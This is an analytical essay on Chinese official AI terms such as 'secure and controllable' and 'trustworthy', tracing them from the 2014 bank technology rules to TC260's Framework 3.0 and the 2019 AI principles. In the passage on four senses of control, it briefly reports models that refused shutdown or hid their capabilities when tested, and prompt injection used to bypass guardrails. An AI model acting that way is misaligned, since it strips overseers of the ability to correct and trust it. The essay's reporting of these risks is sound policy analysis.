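# Trustworthy, controllable and people-centered AI in Chinese official language

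## Who writes China's official language on AI, and what do the key words mean?

Chinese leaders, ministries, standards bodies and state research institutes use a few recurring terms to describe the artificial intelligence (AI) they want. It should be "secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*), "trustworthy" (可信, *kexin*) and "people-centered" (以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*). Officials were already using much of this vocabulary in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI, and the main documents of 2026 still open with it.

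A typical sentence comes from the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guide to AI risks from the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It endorses "people-centered" AI that does good, and the guiding principle of "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable". This could describe a machine that gives correct answers, a chip that no foreign government can withhold, a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics, or a future system that people can still switch off. To narrow down the meaning, a reader needs to know who wrote the sentence, where its wording came from and what range of meanings each key word can have.

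### Who speaks, and with what authority

The vocabulary starts with the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party. Roughly every six weeks, the Politburo, made up of the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, holds a collective study session on one policy issue. An outside expert lectures and Xi Jinping, the general secretary, gives a speech, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The April 2025 session was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary of the sessions.

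The State Council is China's highest executive body, and the ministries under it have their own bodies that write about AI. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee, which issued eight principles for "responsible AI" (the Governance Principles). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which writes largely for companies. CSET (2023) classes CAICT's white papers as research reports. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, offers industry a framework for action and builds on CAICT's 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI.

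The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) belongs to both the Party and the state. It regulates the internet and online content. It is also the executive office of a Party commission on cybersecurity, which the leadership created in early 2014 with Xi as chair (Lee, *Cyberspace Governance in China*, 2022).

TC260 wrote its framework under CAC guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and interpret version 2.0 of the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists CAC's own data and technology center among the drafters of version 3.0, along with research institutes and companies, so the regulator was more closely involved than the term "standards committee" suggests. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*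 (2026) obscures these roles by crediting the document only to "the Chinese government".

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, is the body furthest from power and has no authority to regulate. It released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with universities, other institutes and firms.

### What force each kind of text has

A leader's speech has no legal force, but the people who draft laws take direction from it, so any ranking of Chinese documents has to combine political authority with legal effect. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's AI policy, lists the legal texts in order, starting with the amended Cybersecurity Law, which now covers AI, followed by departmental rules on particular risks such as generative AI, and then standards. The full list below adds the political texts and runs roughly from strongest to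 weakest.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example for AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi, as head of Party and state | Politburo session, April 2025 | No legal force; sets direction and wording for everyone below |
| Plan | State Council | National AI plan, 2017 | Gives ministries and local governments goals and tasks |
| Law | National legislature | Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Binds companies and individuals |
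| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries | Rules on generative AI | Binds the firms it covers, within the limits of the law |
| National standard | Standards authorities, with committees such as TC260 | Technical and ethical standards for AI | Often voluntary, unless a law or rule requires it |
| Principles and frameworks | Expert committees, TC260, BAAI | Governance Principles; Framework 3.0 | Voluntary |
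| White paper | CAICT and other think tanks | White paper on trustworthy AI, 2021 | Research and advice |

The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. Plans lead to laws. The State Council's 2017 plan, available in English in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws and regulations. Voluntary texts can also have consequences. Framework 3.0 comes from a standards committee but is not itself a standard, and the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it guidance without mandatory force. Wen adds that regulators can still measure companies against it. A firm that ignores it therefore takes some risk, even though it breaks no law.

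Party leaders give the greatest policymaking authority to texts they have approved collectively, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans, according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American think tank RAND. A speech by Xi therefore does not always settle the matter, even at the top.

### Set phrases

Wang writes about the *tifa* (提法), a set phrase that stands for a policy decision. In China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012), Qian Gang calls such phrases "watchwords" and stresses that the Party always uses them deliberately. Leaders first argue over a policy in internal channels and agree on a phrase that sums up the result. Party media then publish the phrase with explanations. Lower-level officials repeat it word for word to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), or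 declaring one's position.

Since the phrase stands for the decision, a change of wording can signal a change of policy. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, wrote in 1978 that "a minute difference in *tifa* is a massive difference in theory." In 2013 Party leaders raised the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Wang shows that Party outlets explained at length why the new adjective was more accurate.

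A phrase can also fail to spread. In 2014 Xi began trying out slogans that gave security the same priority as economic development, which had been the Party's first priority, but other leaders did not adopt them. The leadership did not jointly adopt "an integrated approach to development and security" until 2020. Chinese newspapers immediately began using the phrase far more often. Wang counted 40 uses in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

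The AI vocabulary of 2026 moved much faster. Xi (2026) opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, that urged all countries to adopt a people-centered approach. The second of his four proposals was to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable. Two days later Xinhua used that phrase as the headline of its commentary, and on 14 September it appeared in the preface to TC260's Framework 3.0. The preface opens with lines from the speech, and the framework's fifth principle repeats Xi's call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI "always under human control". TC260 also describes its task as finding the right answers to four "questions of the times", the same four questions Xi had put to the conference.

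The sentence quoted at the beginning is therefore good evidence that TC260 follows the leadership, but it does little to clarify what the committee's engineers mean by "controllable". Their meaning is clearer in the lists of risks and countermeasures after the preface, where the drafters had to be specific.

Close reading of this kind can mislead. Wang criticizes analysts for emphasizing that the word *anquan* appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017. A Party newspaper had warned its readers against such counting in 2012. China Media Project gives a similar warning about "myopia and over-sensitivity", after observers searched one official's speech for small changes in tone on Taiwan. The risk is greater with AI because the wording has never fully settled. "Safe, reliable and controllable" appears in the State Council's 2017 plan and in Xi's speeches of 2025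 and 2026, alongside the shorter "secure and controllable", so a switch from one to the other may mean nothing.

### What the words can mean

*Anquan* (安全) joins a character for "peaceful" or "settled" to one for "whole", and means freedom from danger from any source. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers or enemies, while Chinese speakers use *anquan* for food safety (食品安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全) alike. On the bilingual cover of Framework 3.0, 安全 appears in both the title and the committee's name, where the English has "Safety" and "Cybersecurity" respectively.

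Official translators also have no fixed rule for whether to translate *anquan* as "security" or "safety". One of the four questions in the July speech is how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. The English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), uses "security", although "safety" would have done equally well. Sometimes the Chinese author means both. CSET lists a 2019 white paper on *anquan* standards under the title "Security" but describes its contents as "AI security and safety standards".

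*Kekong* (可控) is easier to translate, since the first character works like the English ending "-able" and the second means "control", but its meaning is less definite because the word leaves unclear who controls what. Xi uses it in two senses within a few paragraphs of his April 2025 Politburo speech. He first calls for AI chips and basic software that are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), in CSET's translation, meaning that China should control them rather than depend on foreigners. He then discusses risk, asking for laws, monitoring and early warning, and says AI itself should be safe, reliable and controllable. Here he does not name the controller, who could be the developer, the regulator or people in general. The phrase "secure and controllable" became known abroad through rules on buying information technology, so many foreign readers met the word in the first sense. *Kong* is also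 the second half of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", the term used when an AI system acts outside effective human control.

The *xin* in *kexin* (可信) means "believe" or "trust", and the compound can be translated as "credible", "trusted" or "trustworthy". Something is trusted if somebody relies on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Engineers tend to use the "trusted" sense in *kexin jisuan* (可信计算), or "trusted computing", where hardware checks software for tampering. TC260 uses *kexin* to mean "credible" when it warns that false or biased training data makes a model's output less believable, and "trustworthy" when it sets out principles for AI as a whole.

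When Xi called AI a *kexin* (trustworthy) tool for humanity, Xinhua explained that the word means ensuring AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". This definition explains little because it relies on two other key terms, *anquan* (safe) and *kekong* (controllable). It is also narrower than the usual policy meaning of trustworthy AI, which also includes explainability, data protection and clear responsibility.

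*Yi ren wei ben* (以人为本) literally means "taking people as the root". *Ren* has the same form in the singular and plural, and it can refer to an individual with interests of their own, to human beings as opposed to machines, or to the population whose welfare a government undertakes to improve. The phrase does not specify who decides what people need. Chinese officials also use it to translate the G20's "human-centered" AI. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan has "people-centric development thinking" in a passage on livelihoods and welfare, where the meaning is closer to the population than to the individual.

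### Four senses

Most official passages use these words in one of four senses, and TC260's Framework 3.0 accommodates all four under the single heading of *anquan* risk.

The plainest meaning is technical reliability. The danger here is a defective system, which engineers are supposed to fix. TC260's examples include models that invent facts, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and weak robustness, meaning performance drops when conditions change or someone interferes.

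In passages about technological self-reliance, the danger comes from abroad. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to cut the global AI supply chain, and lists chips, software, tools and services as what China could lose. By this standard, an AI system that works perfectly can still fall short if it depends on foreign suppliers.

Social and political stability covers AI's effects on public order, the information people see and the authority of the state. The framework's first principle calls for prompt action against risks to the public interest and national security. The drafters repeatedly list "illegal information" among the harmful content a model may produce.

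Human control of advanced AI is the sense of "controllable" closest to Western debates about loss of control. TC260 cites reports of models that refused to shut down, or hid their capabilities when they detected a test. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may be unable to foresee how fast or in what direction this will go. In this sense of the word, the danger comes from the AI itself, and the controller is humanity or whoever acts on its behalf.

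Many passages have more than one sense. TC260 warns, for example, that an attacker can plant malicious instructions in a model's input to bypass its guardrails and make it output illegal information. The weakness is technical, but how much harm it causes depends on what Chinese law forbids people to publish.

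## Where did "secure and controllable" come from?

"Secure and controllable" first drew wide foreign attention in 2014 and 2015, during an argument about the computers in Chinese banks. Like banks elsewhere, Chinese banks ran their critical operations on American products such as IBM servers and Oracle databases. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed PRISM, a program the agency used to collect data held by large American internet companies. According to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash*, Snowden also disclosed that American spy agencies had planted code in exported technology to watch users abroad.

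Schaub (2015), a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, thinks PRISM helped trigger the rules that followed, because it showed the government how exposed the banks' data was. But the worry predated Snowden. The banking regulator had issued general guidelines on technology risk in 2009, and in July 2012 the State Council put information security on the same level as technological development, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015).

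### The banking rules of 2014

The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) and three other government departments issued the first rule, Circular No. 39, on 3 September 2014. The detailed one, Circular No. 317, followed on 26 December. Lawyers writing separately for King & Wood Mallesons and Regulation Tomorrow give these dates, and both circulars have 2014 in their official numbers. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 report from a Washington think tank, instead puts the banking regulation in 2013, and Schaub dates the second circular to 20 January 2015.

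Banks had to make at least 75 percent of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, raising the share by at least 15 percentage points a year from 2015. They also had to spend at least 5 percent of their technology budgets on research into such systems and send the regulator a plan by 15 March 2015.

The regulators' definition was about risk. As Chen, Han and Zhang explain it, technology is secure and controllable if it meets a bank's information security needs and lets the bank manage three risks:

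- Technical risk is the danger that a bank can no longer identify and monitor what may go wrong in a product.
- Outsourcing risk is the danger that a bank loses skills, leaks information or has to stop work because a contractor runs its systems.
- Supply-chain risk is the danger that repairs, support or upgrades stop, because a supply channel breaks or somebody enforces a patent, and the system then fails.

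Under this definition, the bank controls its own equipment. The annex to Circular No. 317 also gave some control to the regulator, CBRC, and to Chinese citizens or institutions. It sorted products into ten categories and 68 subcategories and set requirements for each. For certain products, vendors had to file the source code (the program as its engineers wrote it) with CBRC. For others, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property. Vendors generally also had to set up research and service centers in China. A foreign system could therefore have failed a requirement about who owned the patents even if the bank's engineers understood every part of it, which would have met the first definition of control.

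The circular contained no criterion for deciding whether "controllable" technology had to be Chinese. KPMG took the overall objective to be faster localization of the banks' technology, and listed among the aims that core technologies should not depend on outsiders. It also thought that foreign firms could qualify through joint ventures or joint research with Chinese ones. Chen and colleagues found that some people in China equated independent control with localization, while others argued that a foreign manufacturer would also be controllable if it shared its intellectual property or opened a technical center in China.

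### Protest and suspension

Foreign companies objected early. On 28 January 2015, the American Chamber of Commerce in China and 17 other US business groups asked Beijing to postpone the new policies, complaining of "intrusive" testing and the disclosure of sensitive intellectual property, according to iTnews' *Tech vendors hit back at new Chinese trade rules*.

The broadest protest was a letter of 13 April that USCIB (2015), an American business council, signed with 30 other associations from the United States, Europe and Japan. The signatories did not distinguish "secure and controllable" from "Chinese-developed and/or controlled". They argued that banks already had every incentive to build secure systems, and that shutting out some technologies would make Chinese networks less secure. They asked for a written suspension and a formal public consultation.

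CBRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Circular No. 317 in a notice dated the same day as this letter, so the letter can hardly have caused the decision. China had agreed to a delay two weeks earlier, during a visit by the US Treasury secretary, according to an American official cited in the South China Morning Post's *China suspends bank technology restrictions opposed by US*.

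Pressure from inside China probably added to the American pressure. The regulators attributed the suspension to comments from banks and "related parties". Gene Cao, an analyst at Forrester, told Reuters that the banks had little confidence in domestic products, and that if Chinese equipment failed, the bank would take the blame and the regulator might not. The consultant James McGregor, in Euro2day's *China eases back on plans to regulate bank technology*, called the suspension "likely a tactical retreat" while the authorities worked out which foreign products they could replace.

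Zhao Zeliang, a CAC official, told foreign trade associations that parts of the circular did not fit China's national principles and positions and needed revision. Zhao added that the government would still require CBRC to improve security in the banks, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*.

In January 2015, before the rule was suspended, the central bank made "secure and controllable" a principle for mobile finance. It told banks to prefer "autonomously controllable" products and encryption methods, Xinhua's *China Securities Journal* reported. The phrase stayed in use after the suspension. Banks and other Chinese companies began informally asking vendors whether they were "secure and controllable", according to CSIS, and Chinese vendors used the words in their marketing although nobody had officially defined them. By November 2016, foreign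 associations were complaining about the same requirement in insurance and other sectors, in a letter published by BusinessEurope (2016).

### How TC260 turned the phrase into a score

One of the main foreign complaints was that nobody could say what the phrase meant. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, responded with a way to measure it. SC Magazine reported that the committee admitted foreign members in 2016, including Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM. This gave the companies a place to object, though CSIS found that their influence remained limited. When a working group that included foreign members voted down one encryption proposal, TC260 moved the proposal to a group with no foreign members.

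In late 2016, technology companies objected to draft standards from TC260 that listed source code among the materials suppliers should submit. Parmar (2016), in *Tech Giants Push Back Against China's New Cyber Security Bill*, described this requirement as part of the new Cybersecurity Law. Microsoft told the committee that sharing the code "only proves there is source code", according to DatacenterDynamics' *US tech companies try to fight China's new cyber security rules*. The European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) asked for clarity about the future status of the standards, which were officially only recommendations. CSIS later heard from industry sources that TC260 had deleted the source-code requirement from the final versions, but the companies still worried that evaluators could ask for code under vaguer headings such as "testing"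 or "verification".

The finished standards came out on 17 September 2018 and took effect on 1 April 2019. One part sets out general principles, and the other four cover processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. In the first part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), the drafters defined the goal as protecting three rights of the user:

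- The right to control data means that a supplier may not take a user's data without permission.
- The right to control the product means that a supplier may not operate or manipulate it over the network without permission.
- The right to choose products means that a supplier may not exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing an update, withholding reasonable technical support or maliciously cutting off supply.

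These rights closely follow the risks that CAC listed in February 2017, when it drafted a security review for technology bought by operators of critical infrastructure. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted that the CAC draft also required protection against "possible harms to national security and the public interest", which a regulator can interpret broadly. So the state kept some control alongside users, even where the text was about users.

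An evaluation begins when a user applies for one. Evaluators first check any "priority" items, and a product that fails one scores zero. The drafters give the example of a processor whose supplier has not properly dealt with a court ruling of patent or copyright infringement. Evaluators then award points for development and production, supply chain, and maintenance and service. The government set no passing mark, and customers decide what score to demand. CSIS pointed out that they can refuse to buy products that score lower.

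CSIS picked out three criteria as difficult for foreign firms. Reproducible design requires a supplier to "completely reproduce the full process of product design" and explain every critical technology in it. Product sustainability covers whether the product and its core team are free from economic and political influence. Encryption compliance concerns China's national cryptography rules and is a fairly small part of the score.

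Suppose a Chinese bank asks for an evaluation of two processors, one from an American company and one from a Chinese company that licenses part of the design from abroad. The outcomes below are estimates based on the criteria.

| Criterion | American supplier | Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property (priority item) | Passes if no court has found infringement | Same test, so an unresolved ruling against it means zero |
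| Reproducible design | Has the full records, but would have to reveal trade secrets, and US export law might forbid some disclosures | Can document its own work easily; loses points for licensed parts it cannot explain |
| Product sustainability | Weak, since Washington could stop sales | Stronger, unless a foreign factory makes the chip |
| Encryption compliance | Weak if the chip uses only international algorithms; a redesign would cost money | Probably uses Chinese algorithms already |
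| Handling of users' data | Depends on its conduct | Depends on its conduct |

The American chip could have fewer flaws and still score lower overall. Its supplier can improve some of the scores by spending money or disclosing secrets, but it would still be subject to American law. The Chinese supplier has a real advantage only to the extent that the chip's technology is its own, so a company that only relabeled foreign technology should score poorly in an honest evaluation.

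### Security and protectionism

The Chinese security argument is stronger than its foreign critics usually acknowledged. Buyers of closed software cannot see what is in it, and Snowden's disclosures had made backdoors, hidden ways in for outsiders, a real concern. According to CIO Dive, China held that only source code could prove that a product had no backdoors and that hackers could not compromise it.

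Dependence is a separate problem, and it would exist even if every foreign supplier were honest. A bank that cannot repair or replace its main system depends on the company that can, and on that company's government. In April 2018, five months before the TC260 standards came out, the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE soon had to stop its main operations, and better engineering by its American suppliers would not have prevented this. Even a banker at a foreign bank in China told Reuters in 2015 that the government's concern was reasonable, though the banker thought complying with the rules was technically impossible.

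CSIS called "secure and controllable" one of the Chinese government's "code words" for favoring local companies, and said it rested on the false assumption that a product is safer because of where it comes from. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told SC Magazine that the term had generally referred to Chinese intellectual property. Intel argued that handing over source code would hurt innovation and make products less secure.

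The two explanations fit different parts of the rules. Inspecting source code is an imperfect response to backdoors, because the inspector also has to establish that the product on sale was built from the same code. Chinese ownership of a patent protects a bank from being cut off, though it doesn't reveal backdoors. The research quota and the demand for laboratories in China are the hardest to justify as security for a particular bank, and make more sense as support for Chinese industry. Schaub, who took the security motive seriously, also thought it likely that the government wanted to build up domestic suppliers. The circulars connect the two aims so closely that it makes little sense to call one the real reason and the other a pretext.

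### From bank computers to AI

In its AI plan of July 2017, the State Council applied this vocabulary to the development of AI as a whole and its effects on society, a much broader subject than purchasing. The risk passage, in DigiChina's translation, describes AI as a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, challenge law and social theory, violate privacy and disturb international relations. It calls for "forward-looking prevention and guidance on restraint" to ensure "the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The plan does not name a controller, but it assigns tasks to ministries and local governments, so the state is the obvious candidate.

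Another, more concrete passage covers supervision. Officials should watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and keep its development within secure and controllable limits. To do this, they should build early-warning systems, hold designers accountable, supervise how people apply AI, and test products for risk, uncertainty and interpretability. By 2025, China was to be able to assess and control AI security. Developers and users therefore have their own duties, while the state supervises the whole process from algorithm to application.

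The plan also expressed concern about dependence and admitted that China lagged in high-end chips, core algorithms and basic software. But it treated this as a weakness in research and industry, separately from the passage on risk, and it encouraged foreign AI companies to set up research centers in China. A reader who knew the phrase from the banking dispute and took "controllable" to mean "Chinese-made" would have misunderstood most of the risk passage.

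Robin Li, head of the search and AI company Baidu, called security and controllability the highest principle of AI research and development in May 2018. CSIS cites the remark as evidence that private companies had begun to use the term to promote their products. That may be so, but Li was speaking about AI ethics, and his example was a driverless car that hackers could turn into a weapon. He wanted the vehicle kept under control, with its maker responsible for keeping attackers out. The example would apply equally to a car with foreign parts. A company could use the phrase both to please the government and to make a technical point.

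Xi took up the wording on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, he asked for closer study and prevention of AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security and to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" again describes AI as a whole, and Xi was addressing the officials who would have to direct the work. He used the word when discussing risk and dealt with self-reliance in another part of the speech, where he said China must keep the key core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands.

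CAICT's AI security white paper of the same year linked AI security to China's dependence on foreign technology. The excerpts in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) propose six areas of AI security management: laws, standards, technical methods, assessments, trained staff and a "controllable ecology", meaning an industrial base without bottlenecks that China cannot resolve for itself. The white paper described Chinese AI as an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations, and counted this among the sources of security risk. It called for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms to solve the "stranglehold" problem, the danger that a foreign supplier could cut off something essential.

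Here "controllable" means that Chinese research institutes and companies should control the supply of technology. Yet the same white paper also lists opaque algorithms, biased training data and malicious use among AI's risks, and says regulators should keep the effects of new technology within a "controllable range". Its solution to the "stranglehold" problem is also less isolationist than that word suggests. Alongside homegrown innovation, it calls for China to import more technology, work with foreign partners and learn from both.

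### Does the self-reliance meaning persist?

The older meaning survives, although officials now tend to express it in other words. In April 2025, Xi called for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, using a term that the central bank had applied to mobile finance ten years earlier. TC260's Framework 3.0 still lists a cut in foreign supplies among the risks of AI. The older measuring system also remains in place. A standards vendor's catalogue from October 2025 lists the processor standard, *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018), as valid.

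In October 2025 a Chinese association for the commercialization of technology circulated another scoring system, a draft standard for grading the "maturity" of technical systems (*技术系统信创成熟度评价体系*). The Chinese title uses *xinchuang* (信创), an abbreviation for innovation in applied information technology and the usual name for the drive to replace foreign hardware and software. The English title translates this as "self-reliance and controllable". It is only a draft of a voluntary standard, but it shows that Chinese drafters treat replacement and control as closely related ideas.

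Government purchasing rules have more force. The Ministry of Finance's *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023) requires government buyers to include every starred item in an attached standard for operating systems as a substantive requirement. The first starred item in that standard, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), is compatibility with several processor families, including the Chinese designs LoongArch and SW64 as well as ARM, MIPS and the x86 family made by Intel and AMD. A buyer whose operating system runs on all of them can move from an Intel chip to a Chinese one without replacing the software. Buyers may specify which families they need, and x86 is on the list, so the item prepares for a switch to Chinese chips but does not require one.

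National Law Review (2026) reported that the Office of the US Trade Representative again named "secure and controllable" policies among its concerns in its 2026 annual review of intellectual property protection. In a separate report on trade barriers, the office says that Beijing is still pursuing plans to replace foreign technology, according to The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026). The office speaks for American exporters and has complained about the same policies for years, so the Chinese documents are better evidence of what Beijing intends.

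Practice is less consistent than either government's language. Tsinghua University, one of China's leading state universities, requires Intel Xeon 6 processors with at least 120 cores each in *高性能计算CPU服务器采购技术要求*, its specification for expanding a high-performance computing cluster. Any alternative model must be at least as fast and come from the same brand.

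## What did the Beijing AI Principles and the government principles say?

Between 25 May and 17 June 2019, a research institute, an alliance of technology companies and a government expert committee in China each published principles for AI. All three said AI systems should be controllable. Foreign companies had learned that word through the issue of dependence on foreign suppliers, but none of the three documents mentioned that dependence. They covered how a system behaves, who can check it and who is responsible when it does harm.

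### The Beijing AI Principles

The research institute BAAI published its Beijing AI Principles first. According to the English version, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Academy and an industry alliance endorsed the text the day it was released. TechNode (2019) counts Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers, though they seem to have taken part only as members of the alliance.

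The English version of the principles gives 25 May as their release date, while TechNode and DigiChina give 28 May. The earlier date is right. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) appeared on 26 May and reported that the institutions had unveiled the principles on Saturday, 25 May. The later date may come from press coverage, since a nearly identical China Daily article, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), has 28 May at the top and 25 May in the text.

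The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed BAAI, according to *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools. TechNode wrote that the ministry had very likely approved the principles, but that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed them.

Seven of the fifteen principles are about research and development. Under "Do Good" and "For Humanity", AI should benefit people and the environment, and developers should respect human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". "Be Responsible" calls for developers to take concrete steps against the ethical, legal and social risks of their products. "Be Diverse and Inclusive" is about people whom AI might neglect, and "Open and Share" promotes open platforms so that nobody monopolizes data.

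The technical demands are in "Control Risks" and "Be Ethical". Under "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems to protect the data, the system itself and the environment in which it operates. For a driverless car, this would mean guarding the records of passengers' journeys, keeping faults and intruders out of the software, and avoiding hitting people. Controllability here is a quality that engineers improve by degrees, like reliability, and the principles do not specify who should have control.

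"Be Ethical" treats trustworthiness as a result of good design. Developers should make a system as fair as possible, more transparent, explainable and predictable, and easier to trace, audit and hold to account. The Beijing drafters therefore put the two key words in separate principles, linking "controllable" with robustness and safety, and "trustworthy" with fairness and openness to inspection.

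Under the three principles on use, users should know enough to run an AI system as its designers intended. People affected by AI should give informed consent, and if something unexpected happens, they should be able to withdraw their data or leave the service. They should also receive education and training to help them adapt emotionally and technically.

The last five of the fifteen principles concern governance. "Optimizing Employment" advises caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on jobs. "Adaptation and Moderation" calls for rules that change as AI develops and do not hinder its proper use. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields.

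"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for cooperation across disciplines, organizations and regions to "avoid malicious AI race", share experience and cope with AI's effects through a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". The principle does not specify who is racing, and its wording could apply both to companies that cut corners to beat a competitor and to governments seeking military advantage. Zeng has since argued more bluntly for cooperation between China and the United States, saying in a TIME profile that "We must collaborate" (Henshall, 2023).

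Zeng's later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, describe a move from risk prevention, which he labels passive, to optimizing symbiosis, which he labels active. Symbiosis is a biological term for different species living closely together, and Zeng applies it to people and AI. On this view, people have to work out how to live well alongside AI as well as prevent harm.

### Why the drafters named superintelligence

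*From What to How* found a "remarkable similarity" between the Beijing AI Principles and those that European and international bodies had already published. TechNode thought the Beijing principles had more substance than those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released on 22 May, partly because the Beijing drafters acknowledged the risks of much more advanced AI.

The fifteenth of the Beijing AI Principles, "Long-term Planning", calls on researchers to keep studying the potential dangers of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI usually means AI that can match people across all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. Augmented intelligence is an odd inclusion, since the term more often refers to tools that extend human thinking. The principle also suggests "strategic designs" to ensure that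 AI will always benefit society and nature.

The clause imposes very little. Research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered", but the clause doesn't specify who should pay for the research or what should happen if it reveals a serious danger. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an overview of national approaches, makes the clause sound stronger by describing it as a call for continuous "preventive and forecasting policy".

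Such clauses already existed abroad, and Zeng knew of them. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, had clauses on superintelligence and on avoiding a race. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), the paper from a project Zeng started to compare AI principles from around the world, cites them. A research center under China's science ministry supported the study, so the ministry was funding work on AI principles before either set of Chinese principles appeared.

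Zeng's fullest explanations come from later years. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. If it does, researchers need to start long before anyone builds a superintelligence, which is a good reason to include a research clause in a 2019 text. In the slides he also considers an AI that can evolve by itself and learns to exploit human limitations to reach its goals.

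Zeng has held to this position. MIRI notes that he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he explains why safety should be the top priority in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). His worries may have grown as AI improved, so these statements can't prove what the drafters were thinking in 2019, but they make it unlikely that the clause was included only for show.

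### The government's eight principles

The science ministry set up its expert committee in March 2019, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chair. According to its announcement, the committee gathered suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted outside parties. DigiChina adds that the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations. On 17 June the committee published eight Governance Principles for "responsible AI".

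Principle I, on harmony and friendliness, makes the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI, with "societal security" and respect for people's rights as preconditions. Under Principle II, developers should remove bias at every stage, from collecting data to applying the product. Principle III, on inclusivity, calls for green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development. Three of those adjectives come from the list of "development concepts" the Party has used since 2015. Principle IV gives individuals a right to know and choose what happens to their personal data, and calls for a way to revoke permission.

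Principle V has the heading 安全可控, which DigiChina translates as "secure/safe and controllable". Its two sentences contain ten technical terms. The committee defined none of them, so the table gives their usual meanings.

| What the committee wanted | Term | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | Transparency (透明性) | Outsiders can see how the system works |
| | Explainability (可解释性) | Somebody can give the reasons for a particular result |
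| | Reliability (可靠性) | The system does its job consistently |
| | Controllability (可控性) | People can direct the system and intervene in it |
| Gradual achievement | Auditable (可审核) | An inspector can examine the system and its records |
| | Supervisable (可监督) | Somebody can oversee the system while it runs |
| | Traceable (可追溯) | An investigator can follow a result back to its causes |
| | Trustworthy (可信赖) | People have good reason to rely on the system |
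| Strengthening | Robustness (鲁棒性) | Unusual conditions do not make the system fail |
| | Resistance to interference (抗干扰性) | Noise or tampering does not distort the results |

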